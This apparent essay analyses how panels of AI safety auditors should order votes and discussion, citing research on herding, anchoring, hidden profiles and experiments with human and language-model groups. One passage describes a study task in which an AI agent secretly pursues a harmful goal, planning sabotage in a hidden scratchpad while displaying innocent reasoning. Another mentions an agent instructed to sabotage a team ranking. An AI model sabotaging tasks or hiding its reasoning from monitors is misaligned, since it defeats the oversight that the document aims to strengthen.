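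*Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (Alpern and Chen, 2021) proves that, with yes-or-no evidence, second is the only voting position for the best of three auditors that always gives the verdict they would reach by pooling their evidence, whatever their skills. In that order, the first two votes reveal what those auditors know, so either the verdict is already settled or the third auditor votes knowing all the evidence. A panel can therefore safely let its best auditor vote second even if it is unsure how good that auditor is.

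Voting last can be worse than the table suggests. The figures assume that auditors follow their own evidence when it exactly balances an earlier vote. But if the first auditor has 70% skill and the second has 65%, the second always copies the first. Their two votes decide the outcome, so the panel is right 70% of the time, however good the last auditor is.

Herding also makes agreement misleading. Five auditors who are each right 70% of the time and vote in secret are unanimous 17% of the time. If they vote in turn, the rest copy the first two whenever those two agree, so the vote is unanimous 58% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls only from 83.7% to 81.9%, but a reader who assumes five matching votes are independent will think the verdict is 98.6% likely to be right. The correct figure is 84.5%, because only the first two votes carry information.

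### Evidence that comes in degrees

An auditor's evidence is usually stronger on some systems than on others. Alpern and Chen model this by letting each auditor's evidence range from strongly favouring one answer, through neutral, to strongly favouring the other. Later voters see an auditor's vote but not the strength of the evidence behind it. Skill in this model ranges from 50% to 75%.

When three auditors differ in skill, the best voting order is always the auditor of median skill first, then the most skilled, then the least skilled. The most skilled auditor sometimes has almost neutral evidence, and then benefits from having heard another vote, preferably from the better of the other two. The least skilled auditor does the most harm in second place, because they may copy the first vote and decide the outcome before the most skilled auditor has voted.

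For auditors with 55%, 65% and 75% skill, Alpern and Chen's formulas give the following results:

| Voting order | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Median, highest, lowest | 77.3% |
| Highest, median, lowest | 75.5% |
| Secret vote | 72.1% |
| Lowest, median, highest | 70.9% |
| Median, lowest, highest | 65.0% |

Even a secret vote weighted by skill would be right only 75.0% of the time, because the best auditor's vote would always decide the outcome. Open voting can do better because auditors defer to earlier votes only when their own evidence is weak.

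Open voting loses this advantage when skills are similar. Three auditors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78.4% of the time in a secret vote, but 76.7% if they vote in turn. Alpern and Chen compare auditors by their margin, which is how far their skill exceeds 50%. Secret voting is at least as good if each auditor's margin is at least six sevenths of the next better auditor's. Open voting in the best order is at least as good if each margin is at least four thirds of the next weaker auditor's. Skills of 60%, 65% and 70% meet the second condition, so gaps of five percentage points can be enough.

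For bigger panels, Alpern and Chen conjecture, based on simulations, that the best order starts with the median auditor, followed by the more skilled auditors in ascending order of skill and then the less skilled in descending order. A panel of five with skills from 52.5% to 72.5% was right 77.0% of the time with this order, compared with 75.5% when the most skilled voted first, 71.5% when the least skilled voted first, and 64.2% with the worst order they found.

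If each auditor also reveals their evidence when they vote, voting from most to least skilled is best for any odd number of auditors. Later auditors don't have to copy earlier votes without seeing the evidence behind them, and the strongest evidence usually comes first, so more votes can draw on it. But a panel that can share all its evidence has little reason to vote in turn. If everyone presents their findings before anyone votes, every vote can use all of them.

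### When experts want to look well informed

Some institutions have long had junior members speak or vote first. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases so that they would not contradict the chief judge. US Supreme Court justices traditionally discussed a case in descending order of seniority and then voted in ascending order, reportedly to protect newer members from pressure. In recent practice, the justices usually indicate their votes as they speak, so a separate vote is unnecessary.

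Ottaviani and Sørensen study experts who care only about their reputations. The experts speak in turn, a decision-maker acts on what they said, and then everyone learns who was right. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong earlier consensus is probably mistaken, and reporting that evidence would probably damage their reputation, so they repeat the consensus.

With yes-or-no evidence, this behaviour is the same as that of Alpern and Chen's voters, who want their own votes to be right. The two models differ in who makes the decision. Alpern and Chen count votes, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen's decision-maker weighs each statement by the speaker's skill and ignores those that merely echo earlier ones. This makes a large difference to the five-auditor panel:

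| Order | Simple majority | Decision-maker weighs the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong auditors, then three weak ones | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Three weak auditors, then two strong ones | 80.1% | 92.7% |
| All at once | 87.7% | 92.7% |

When the three weak auditors vote first, the first two agree 52% of the time. When they agree, the third copies them, which creates a majority before either strong auditor has voted. A decision-maker who weighs the statements can still listen to the strong auditors and overrule the three weak ones.

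The result in the first row depends on the second strong auditor being willing to contradict the first. If the first has 91% skill and the second has 90%, the second always copies the first, as do the weak auditors, and accuracy falls to 91.0%. If the slightly weaker of the two speaks first, both reveal their evidence.

Letting juniors speak first does not always work, even when the decision-maker weighs the statements. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, four experts have skills of 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3%. If the two weakest speak first and agree, the third expert's evidence is too weak to contradict them, so the third statement adds no information. Suppose the first three experts all have evidence of danger and the best has evidence of safety. The first three experts' combined evidence outweighs the best expert's, but the decision-maker learns only what the first two know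 and wrongly concludes that the system is safe.

If the best expert speaks third and disagrees with the first two, the odds are close to even, so the remaining expert can speak honestly and decide the outcome. Having the best expert speak third gives the right answer 85.3% of the time. A strict juniors-first order is right 83.3% of the time, no better than asking the best expert alone. Starting with the best expert also gives 83.3%, because everyone else copies them.

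With five experts of nearly equal skill, no speaking order guarantees that all the useful evidence comes out. Once the first two agree, no single expert has strong enough evidence to contradict them, even if the other three would all have disagreed on their own. Choosing each speaker based on what earlier ones said can help, but it does not fully solve this problem.

Making one auditor more skilled can make the group's decision less accurate. Alpern and Chen give an example in which three auditors with skills of 50%, 51.25% and 72.5% vote in that fixed order, and the majority is right 61.9% of the time. If the first auditor improves to 52.5%, the second starts copying the first. Those two votes form a majority, so the best auditor's vote no longer matters and accuracy falls to 52.5%. In Alpern and Chen's model of three voters, using the best order prevents such losses. But Ottaviani and Sørensen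 construct a panel of five in which improving an expert lowers accuracy even when the decision-maker chooses the best order again after the improvement. Their example depends on finely balanced skills, so it gives little reason to hire less skilled auditors.

These results also depend on an even prior. With an even prior, experts who speak simultaneously all report honestly, and the decision-maker learns everything they know. Honest reporting can fail when most systems are safe. For example, if the prior probability of danger is 10%, evidence of danger from an auditor with 80% skill raises it only to 31%. An auditor who mainly wants to be right will therefore report "no problem found" whatever the test shows.

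Speaking in turn can help here. Suppose a colleague with 95% skill goes first and flags the system, which raises the probability of danger to 68%. The other auditor's evidence can now change the answer, so they have a reason to report it honestly. If the pair adopts the more probable answer, they are right 96.7% of the time, compared with 95.0% if they report simultaneously. Asking each auditor what the test found, and judging them by the quality of the test, would avoid the problem whatever the order.

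### When members want the panel to be right

An auditor who cares more about the panel's decision than their own record has less reason to copy. Suppose the best auditor votes first in the panel with one auditor at 80% and two at 70%. If the other two want the panel to be right, they can both vote on their own evidence, which raises the panel's accuracy from the 80.0% it would have if they copied to 82.6%. If the best auditor is right 90% of the time instead, they can both copy the first vote, which keeps the panel's accuracy at 90.0%.

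*Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) studies voters of this kind. If the voters are equally well informed, they can all vote as they would in a secret ballot, whatever the order, and none of them has a reason to change. A voter in a secret ballot already reasons as if the others were split so that one more vote would decide the outcome. Seeing the earlier votes adds nothing, because it doesn't matter which of the equally informed voters voted each way.

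When some voters are better informed than others, it matters who voted each way. Dekel and Piccione remark that the better informed should then vote earlier, provided that the evidence is yes-or-no, everyone wants the same decision, and the voters can be clearly ranked by the quality of their information. They only sketch the proof. They also say that examples in which the best-informed voter should not go first are easy to construct, and they doubt that a general rule exists. Alpern and Chen find a general rule for three voters, but they assume that each voter wants their own vote to be correct, rather than the group's decision.

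The two models also differ on unanimous decisions. In Alpern and Chen's example, a patient will have an operation only if two doctors recommend it, and the second doctor knows what the first said. The patient should see the better doctor first. In Dekel and Piccione's model, order makes no difference under unanimity, even if the voters differ in skill. A vote matters only if everyone else agrees, so voters who care about the outcome make that assumption whatever the voting order.

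If every auditor must consent before a company releases a system, the order in which they speak or vote matters only if they are protecting their own records. Auditing firms depend on their reputations, so a panel should probably assume that its auditors are doing this and, if there are two of them, let the stronger one go first.

### What happened when a drug regulator changed its voting rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Members used to announce and explain their votes one after another. On 1 August 2007, the committees switched to simultaneous electronic voting, with explanations afterwards, because the FDA feared that later voters were following earlier ones.

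*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and 1,091 questions put to a vote. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, as one would expect if members had been herding.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how common herding had been. About half of the experts were estimated to be willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only an estimated 9% of sequential votes were cases of herding. Both can be true because even experts who are willing to follow others have no reason to switch unless the earlier votes contradict their own view strongly enough.

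*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* models a panel in which some members use only their own evidence, others also consider earlier votes, and nobody can tell who is who. A poster for the paper describes two versions of the followers, one that correctly judges how much information the earlier votes contain and one that is naive about it. The estimates therefore depend on assumptions about what members would have thought without seeing earlier votes, which nobody observed directly.

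*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* attributes most of the fall in unanimity to the discussion before the vote. Members who vote simultaneously can't wait to see their colleagues' votes, so they have to find out what others know during the discussion. After the change to simultaneous voting, discussions covered a wider range of topics, members directed a larger share of their questions to one another, and speaking time became more equal. Controlling for the range of topics cut the voting rule's effect on unanimity by more than half and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

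This doesn't rule out herding. In a committee of 11, a herding rate of 9% is about one vote per question, enough to make a ten-to-one vote unanimous. Wider discussion and less herding could each explain part of the fall, and they are hard to separate because all the committees switched at once.

The committees' advice also seems to have improved. Of the drugs that they recommended and the FDA approved, a smaller share later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons or received a boxed warning (the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label). The share of drugs recommended and approved rose slightly, so the committees had not simply become stricter. But other changes after 2007 may have contributed, and the comparison covers only drugs that the committees should have rejected or recommended only with severe restrictions, so it doesn't show how many good drugs they turned down.

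*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel's votes on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. Simple herding should have the opposite effect, since late voters would join the majority. However, the study included only meetings with a dissenting vote, so it left out those in which everyone followed the leaders. The result for simultaneous votes suggests that the order of speaking may matter even when members can't see each other's votes.

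The FDA's experience supports having safety auditors vote simultaneously after a thorough discussion. It does not contradict Alpern and Chen's case for open voting, because the FDA did not order its voters by skill. Few panels know their auditors' skills well enough to choose the best order, and voting openly in a bad order can give much worse results than a secret vote.

### The first speaker as an anchor

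The first speaker can have too much influence even if a secret vote follows. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the pull of an initial number or opinion. The philosophers Stephan Hartmann and Soroush Rafiee Rad have modelled this effect in groups whose members are rational and want to find the truth.

Suppose three auditors state their credences in turn, and after each statement the other two move their own credences halfway towards it. When the second auditor speaks, their credence is already an average of their initial opinion and the first auditor's, so the third auditor counts the first opinion twice. After all three have spoken, the panel's average credence gives the first speaker's initial opinion a weight of 54%, the second's 29% and the third's 17%.

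If the auditors start with credences of 10%, 50% and 60% that a system is unsafe and speak in that order, their average credence ends up at 30%. If they speak in the reverse order, it ends up at 49%, even though they have the same evidence and listen just as attentively. A company that holds back any system with an average above 40% would release this one after the first discussion but not after the second.

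Speaking order can change the outcome even if nobody has private evidence. Fershtman and Segal (2021), in *Social Influence in Legal Deliberations*, consider members who agree on the facts but weigh two criteria differently. Early speakers influence the others without being influenced themselves. A chair who understands this can choose an order that favours a particular result, and the best order for doing so depends on whether the group decides by majority or unanimity.

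The model is about preferences, so it fits the less factual questions in an audit, such as whether a developer has "substantially" complied with its safety framework. The chair who sets the speaking order for such questions should not work for the developer. On factual questions, the panel can limit anchoring by collecting written credences before anyone speaks.

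## Experiments with groups of unequal skill

In experiments, groups that discuss a question usually judge it better than their average member does, sometimes better than a vote taken without discussion, but seldom better than their best member. The last comparison should matter most to a company that knows who its best auditor is, but a company that doesn't know can still gain from letting its auditors talk.

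### Pairs who share how sure they are

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested pairs of people on a visual task. Six striped patches flashed on a screen twice, and in one of the two flashes a single patch had slightly higher contrast. Each partner first decided alone which flash contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. In 15 pairs whose partners had similar ability, the joint answers were clearly better than the better partner's own answers.

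In another experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's screen, both screens or neither, at random on each trial. They measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how quickly their answers became reliable as the contrast grew. A line fitted to the results implies that two equally sensitive partners were together about 34% more sensitive than either alone. The advantage vanished when the weaker partner had about 43% of the stronger one's sensitivity. Below 40%, most joint results were worse than the stronger partner's own.

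Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which partners can tell each other only how sure they feel. Each partner's confidence is a signal plus random noise, and the noise is equally large for both. Adding the two confidences adds the signals but also makes the noise √2 times as large. If the partners' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is therefore

(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

This is greater than s₁ only if s₂ is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of s₁. Partners who could share the evidence itself and its reliability would reach a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better partner's. The results for unequal partners fitted the first formula and not the second.

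If every system is equally hard to judge, the formulas can be turned into percentages. Suppose one auditor is right 90% of the time:

| Partner's skill | Pair right if they share only confidence | Pair right if they share the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 80% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| 70% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| 60% | 86.1% | 90.4% |

In the five-auditor panel, a strong auditor who reaches joint verdicts with a weak one would do worse than when working alone, unless the two examine the evidence together.

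The pairs in this experiment could not have known whose screen was noisy, whereas auditors may know who is better. But Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) found in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* that knowing may not help. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much their competence differed, even when they received explicit feedback about the gap or could earn money for joint accuracy. A panel should therefore not rely on its members to discount a weak colleague during a discussion. Weighting the members' verdicts afterwards is safer.

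Two further experiments by Bahrami and colleagues show what pairs need to do better than their better partner. Fourteen pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than that partner, although they learned the right answer after every trial. Eleven other pairs who could talk freely did do better, without ever learning the right answers. The second result is encouraging for auditors, who seldom find out whether they were right. Both results are a reason to ask auditors how sure they are.

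Auditors may not need to talk to each other to get this gain. *Does interaction matter?* describes an earlier study in which always taking the more confident person's answer gave the same kind of gain with no interaction. A panel could do this with written credences, but it should collect them early. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that partners' confidence ratings tend to move towards each other over repeated trials. Once a strong and a weak auditor sound equally sure, the panel can no longer use their confidence to decide whom to believe.

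### Pooling without talk

A skill gap also limits how much a group can gain from voting without discussion. Kurvers and colleagues reported in 2016 that pooling doctors' independent diagnoses helps when the doctors are similarly accurate. This fits the earlier arithmetic of majority voting, in which a member who is much more accurate than the others should decide alone.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, apply the same idea to people and AI. One person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. With independent errors, a human skill of h and an AI skill of m, the final answer is right with probability

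h² + 2hm(1 − h).

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority of three people. The tree needs an average of 1.38 people per case, while a three-person vote that stops once two agree needs 2.42. With people at 70%, the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than 84.5% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, for example, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time.

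Berger and colleagues tried the procedure on six existing datasets of human and machine judgments, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. Each had between 52 and 1,000 cases and more than 100 human judges. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. One reason is that people's answers were more correlated with one another's than with the machine's in five of the six datasets.

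On all six datasets, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree. The reason to keep people in the procedure is therefore accountability, or protection against failures that the datasets don't contain. The second reason is strong for a safety panel, since an AI auditor may share blind spots with the system it audits. If the AI is set to flag every system, either person can hold back a release, which suits a company that considers missed dangers far worse than false alarms.

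### What groups fail to mention

Even when the members of a group talk, they may never mention the decisive facts. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that every member knows point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by sharing facts that just one member knows. Groups tend to discuss what everyone knows and so choose the wrong answer.

This can happen even if nobody conceals anything. Suppose five auditors all know the same four reassuring test results, and each also knows one worrying result that the others don't. All nine results are equally strong. Each auditor sees four reasons to think the system safe and one to think it unsafe, although together they have five reasons to think it unsafe. Now suppose they hold a discussion in which each auditor has a 30% chance of mentioning each result they know. A result that all five know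 comes up 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a result that only one knows. Afterwards, each auditor knows all four reassuring results but an average of only 2.2 worrying ones, and has less than a 1% chance of knowing all five.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four AI agents a hidden-profile task that Stasser and colleagues had used with people in 1995. The team ranks four candidates for student president, and each agent has private information about one of them. The teams' errors were 66% larger than the expert benchmark. When the researchers told the teams which agent was the expert on which candidate, the excess fell to 17%. Both figures are uncertain by about 17 percentage points, and on two tasks about surviving a disaster, telling the teams who the expert was barely helped. Still, it takes a panel little effort to list, before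 the discussion, who ran which test, and to ask each auditor first for whatever nobody else has seen.

### AI teams and their best member

In the survival tasks, a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent in each team all the experts' reasoning. After four rounds of discussion and a vote, the team's error was 79% larger than the informed agent's own on the Moon task and 56% larger on the yacht task. Telling the team which agent was the expert made no real difference, as the team's error was then 82% and 59% larger.

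Compromise may explain why the teams fell short of their expert. In transcripts from two of the three tasks, teams did worse the more their members proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and everyone else's (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and better the more they deferred to the expert. Teams of eight also fell further short of their expert than teams of two or four. Because the teams compromised, however, an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage. These teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models that newer systems have long overtaken.

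Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on 100 problems from each of five standard benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion with a hint about the expert | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed exam questions) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
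| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The paper's main result is that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of the standard in the last column, which is a team that always believes whichever member is right. No real panel can do this. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost at most two points on four benchmarks and 10.5 on MATH-500. With only 100 problems, a gap of one or two points could be chance. Discussion also did better than a vote on all five benchmarks.

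With the hint, teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers chose the "expert" for each problem by looking at which models had answered it correctly. A company can only tell its panel who has done well on earlier cases of the same kind, which is a much weaker hint.

### Private answers before and after talk

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other's opinions without the pressure of a meeting. Experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of all the answers, often with reasons, and answer again, usually for several rounds. In later procedures such as the IDEA protocol, experts answer privately, discuss the question, and then answer privately again.

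*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) used a similar design with three small language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. One copy of each then joined a simulated chat room, where they wrote messages of about seven words and tried to agree within ten rounds. In three of the four studies, every model gave another private answer after the chat.

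The table gives the gain as Cohen's d, which here is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. The baseline is the plain average of the group's first answers.

| Task | Cases | Gain from discussion (d) | Best single model compared with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting disks in a jar | 14 photographs | 0.40 | Gemini was better |
| Judging conference papers | 100 papers | 0.25 | Claude was better |
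| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 25 transcripts | 0.30 | No clear difference |
| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 44 outcomes | 0.29 | Gemini was better |

These gains are modest. On the jar task, a typical error shrank from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. The paper also reports effects of 3 to 7, but these come from resampling the same answers thousands of times and are a poor measure of the size of the benefit. Discussion did not help groups made up of three copies of one model.

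In the jar task, some models saw the other members' estimates and revised their own without discussion, much like a Delphi round with no reasons given. The revised estimates were better than their first answers (d = 0.24), and groups that discussed did better than that, by the same amount again.

The sabotage task most resembles an audit. An agent carried out an office task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. It planned the harm in a hidden scratchpad and displayed innocent reasoning. Discussion moved the groups' suspicion scores closer to the truth on 19 of 25 sabotage transcripts. It caused no false alarms on 25 harmless transcripts, but these were so easy that hardly any model had been suspicious of them before discussion.

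Of the 447 final private answers on this task, 417 repeated the group's agreed score exactly. A panel should therefore not count verdicts given after a discussion as separate evidence.

The best model beat the groups on three tasks, but which model was best varied by task. Gemini was the most accurate at jars and football and the least accurate at spotting sabotage. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that discussion among different models is useful because it works without anyone knowing which model is the expert. That seems right for a new kind of fault, but a panel that has test results for its auditors can often do better by using them.

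Another way to limit the damage from a bad discussion is to split people into groups that discuss the question separately. Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that the average answer of small groups that had debated separately was more accurate than the average answer of a large crowd of individuals. With separate groups, a persuasive mistake can spoil one group's answer without reaching the others. For ten auditors, two or three separate meetings may therefore be better than one.

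### Voting or agreeing after a debate

In some proposals for overseeing advanced AI, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

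Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual people from 41.3% to 57.6%. Discussing the debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes did not raise accuracy further, with 63.0% of people right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Majority votes over people's separate answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by each person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, but the gain of about 2.8 points in each case may be due to chance. The comparison between voting and discussion somewhat favours voting, because the voting figures describe group decisions and the discussion figures describe individuals.

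AI judges could lose accuracy by conferring. The accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. The loss came from panels in which most judges started with the right answer, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. A judge in the minority gave in 53.8% of the time if the panel had to agree, and 25.1% of the time if it didn't. Without forced agreement, judges with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than judges with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%).

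In panels of seven drawn from different models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8%) than a right one (11.1%). These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement. All the AI judges in these panels were prompted to hold their beliefs, and some of their resistance to changing answers may have come from following the prompt. Even so, there is little reason to require a unanimous report from a panel of AI auditors.

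### Why talk helps in some experiments and harms in others

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues report that discussion works and Pappu and colleagues that it holds experts back, but their results are much alike:

| Groups | Compared with pooling answers without talk | Compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Different small models (Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues) | Better on all four tasks | Worse on three, unclear on one |
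| Model teams on benchmarks, no hint (Pappu and colleagues) | Better on all five | Slightly worse on four, clearly worse on one |

The skill gap explains much of the difference that remains. Pairs with similar skill outperformed their better member, but very unequal pairs did not. In theory, discussion could overcome the gap by showing members whom to trust. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2016), in *Voting, deliberation and truth*, model a jury that votes repeatedly. Between votes, each member learns from the arguments how reliable the others are and weights their verdicts more accurately. In their simulations, this sometimes beats a simple majority vote. The pairs that Mahmoodi and colleagues studied did not learn in this way, and neither did the AI teams that knew who their expert was.

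It also matters whether members can check one another's arguments. Someone who knows why a signal mirror is useful at sea can explain it, while someone who saw a faint patch for a fraction of a second can only say how sure they are. Pappu and colleagues cite research by Bonner and colleagues that is consistent with this, in which human groups did as well as their expert on a survival task once they knew who the expert was. But the AI teams received such explanations too and still compromised, so a good argument helps only if the listeners act on it. Auditors have an advantage when a finding can be reproduced, because a colleague can rerun an attack that breaks a model's safeguards but has no such test for an impression that the model seemed evasive.

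Collecting private answers before discussion is a sensible precaution, as the earlier problems with drug committees that voted in turn suggest. But this step alone can't explain why the results conflict, because nearly all these experiments included it, even those in which discussion did harm. What happened after the first answers mattered more. The copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worst when they had to agree, and in two separate studies only groups of different models gained from discussion. Copies of one model share the same training, so they have little new information to exchange.

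The researchers could look up the answers to all these tasks, although for the conference papers the "answer" was only the human reviewers' decision. Auditors, by contrast, often never learn whether a system was dangerous, and a skilful model may try to mislead them. A panel could test its procedure on systems with planted faults, comparing verdicts before and after discussion. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, it would need about 90 test cases. Few panels will have that many whole systems, so most would have to use smaller items, such as single transcripts with known sabotage.
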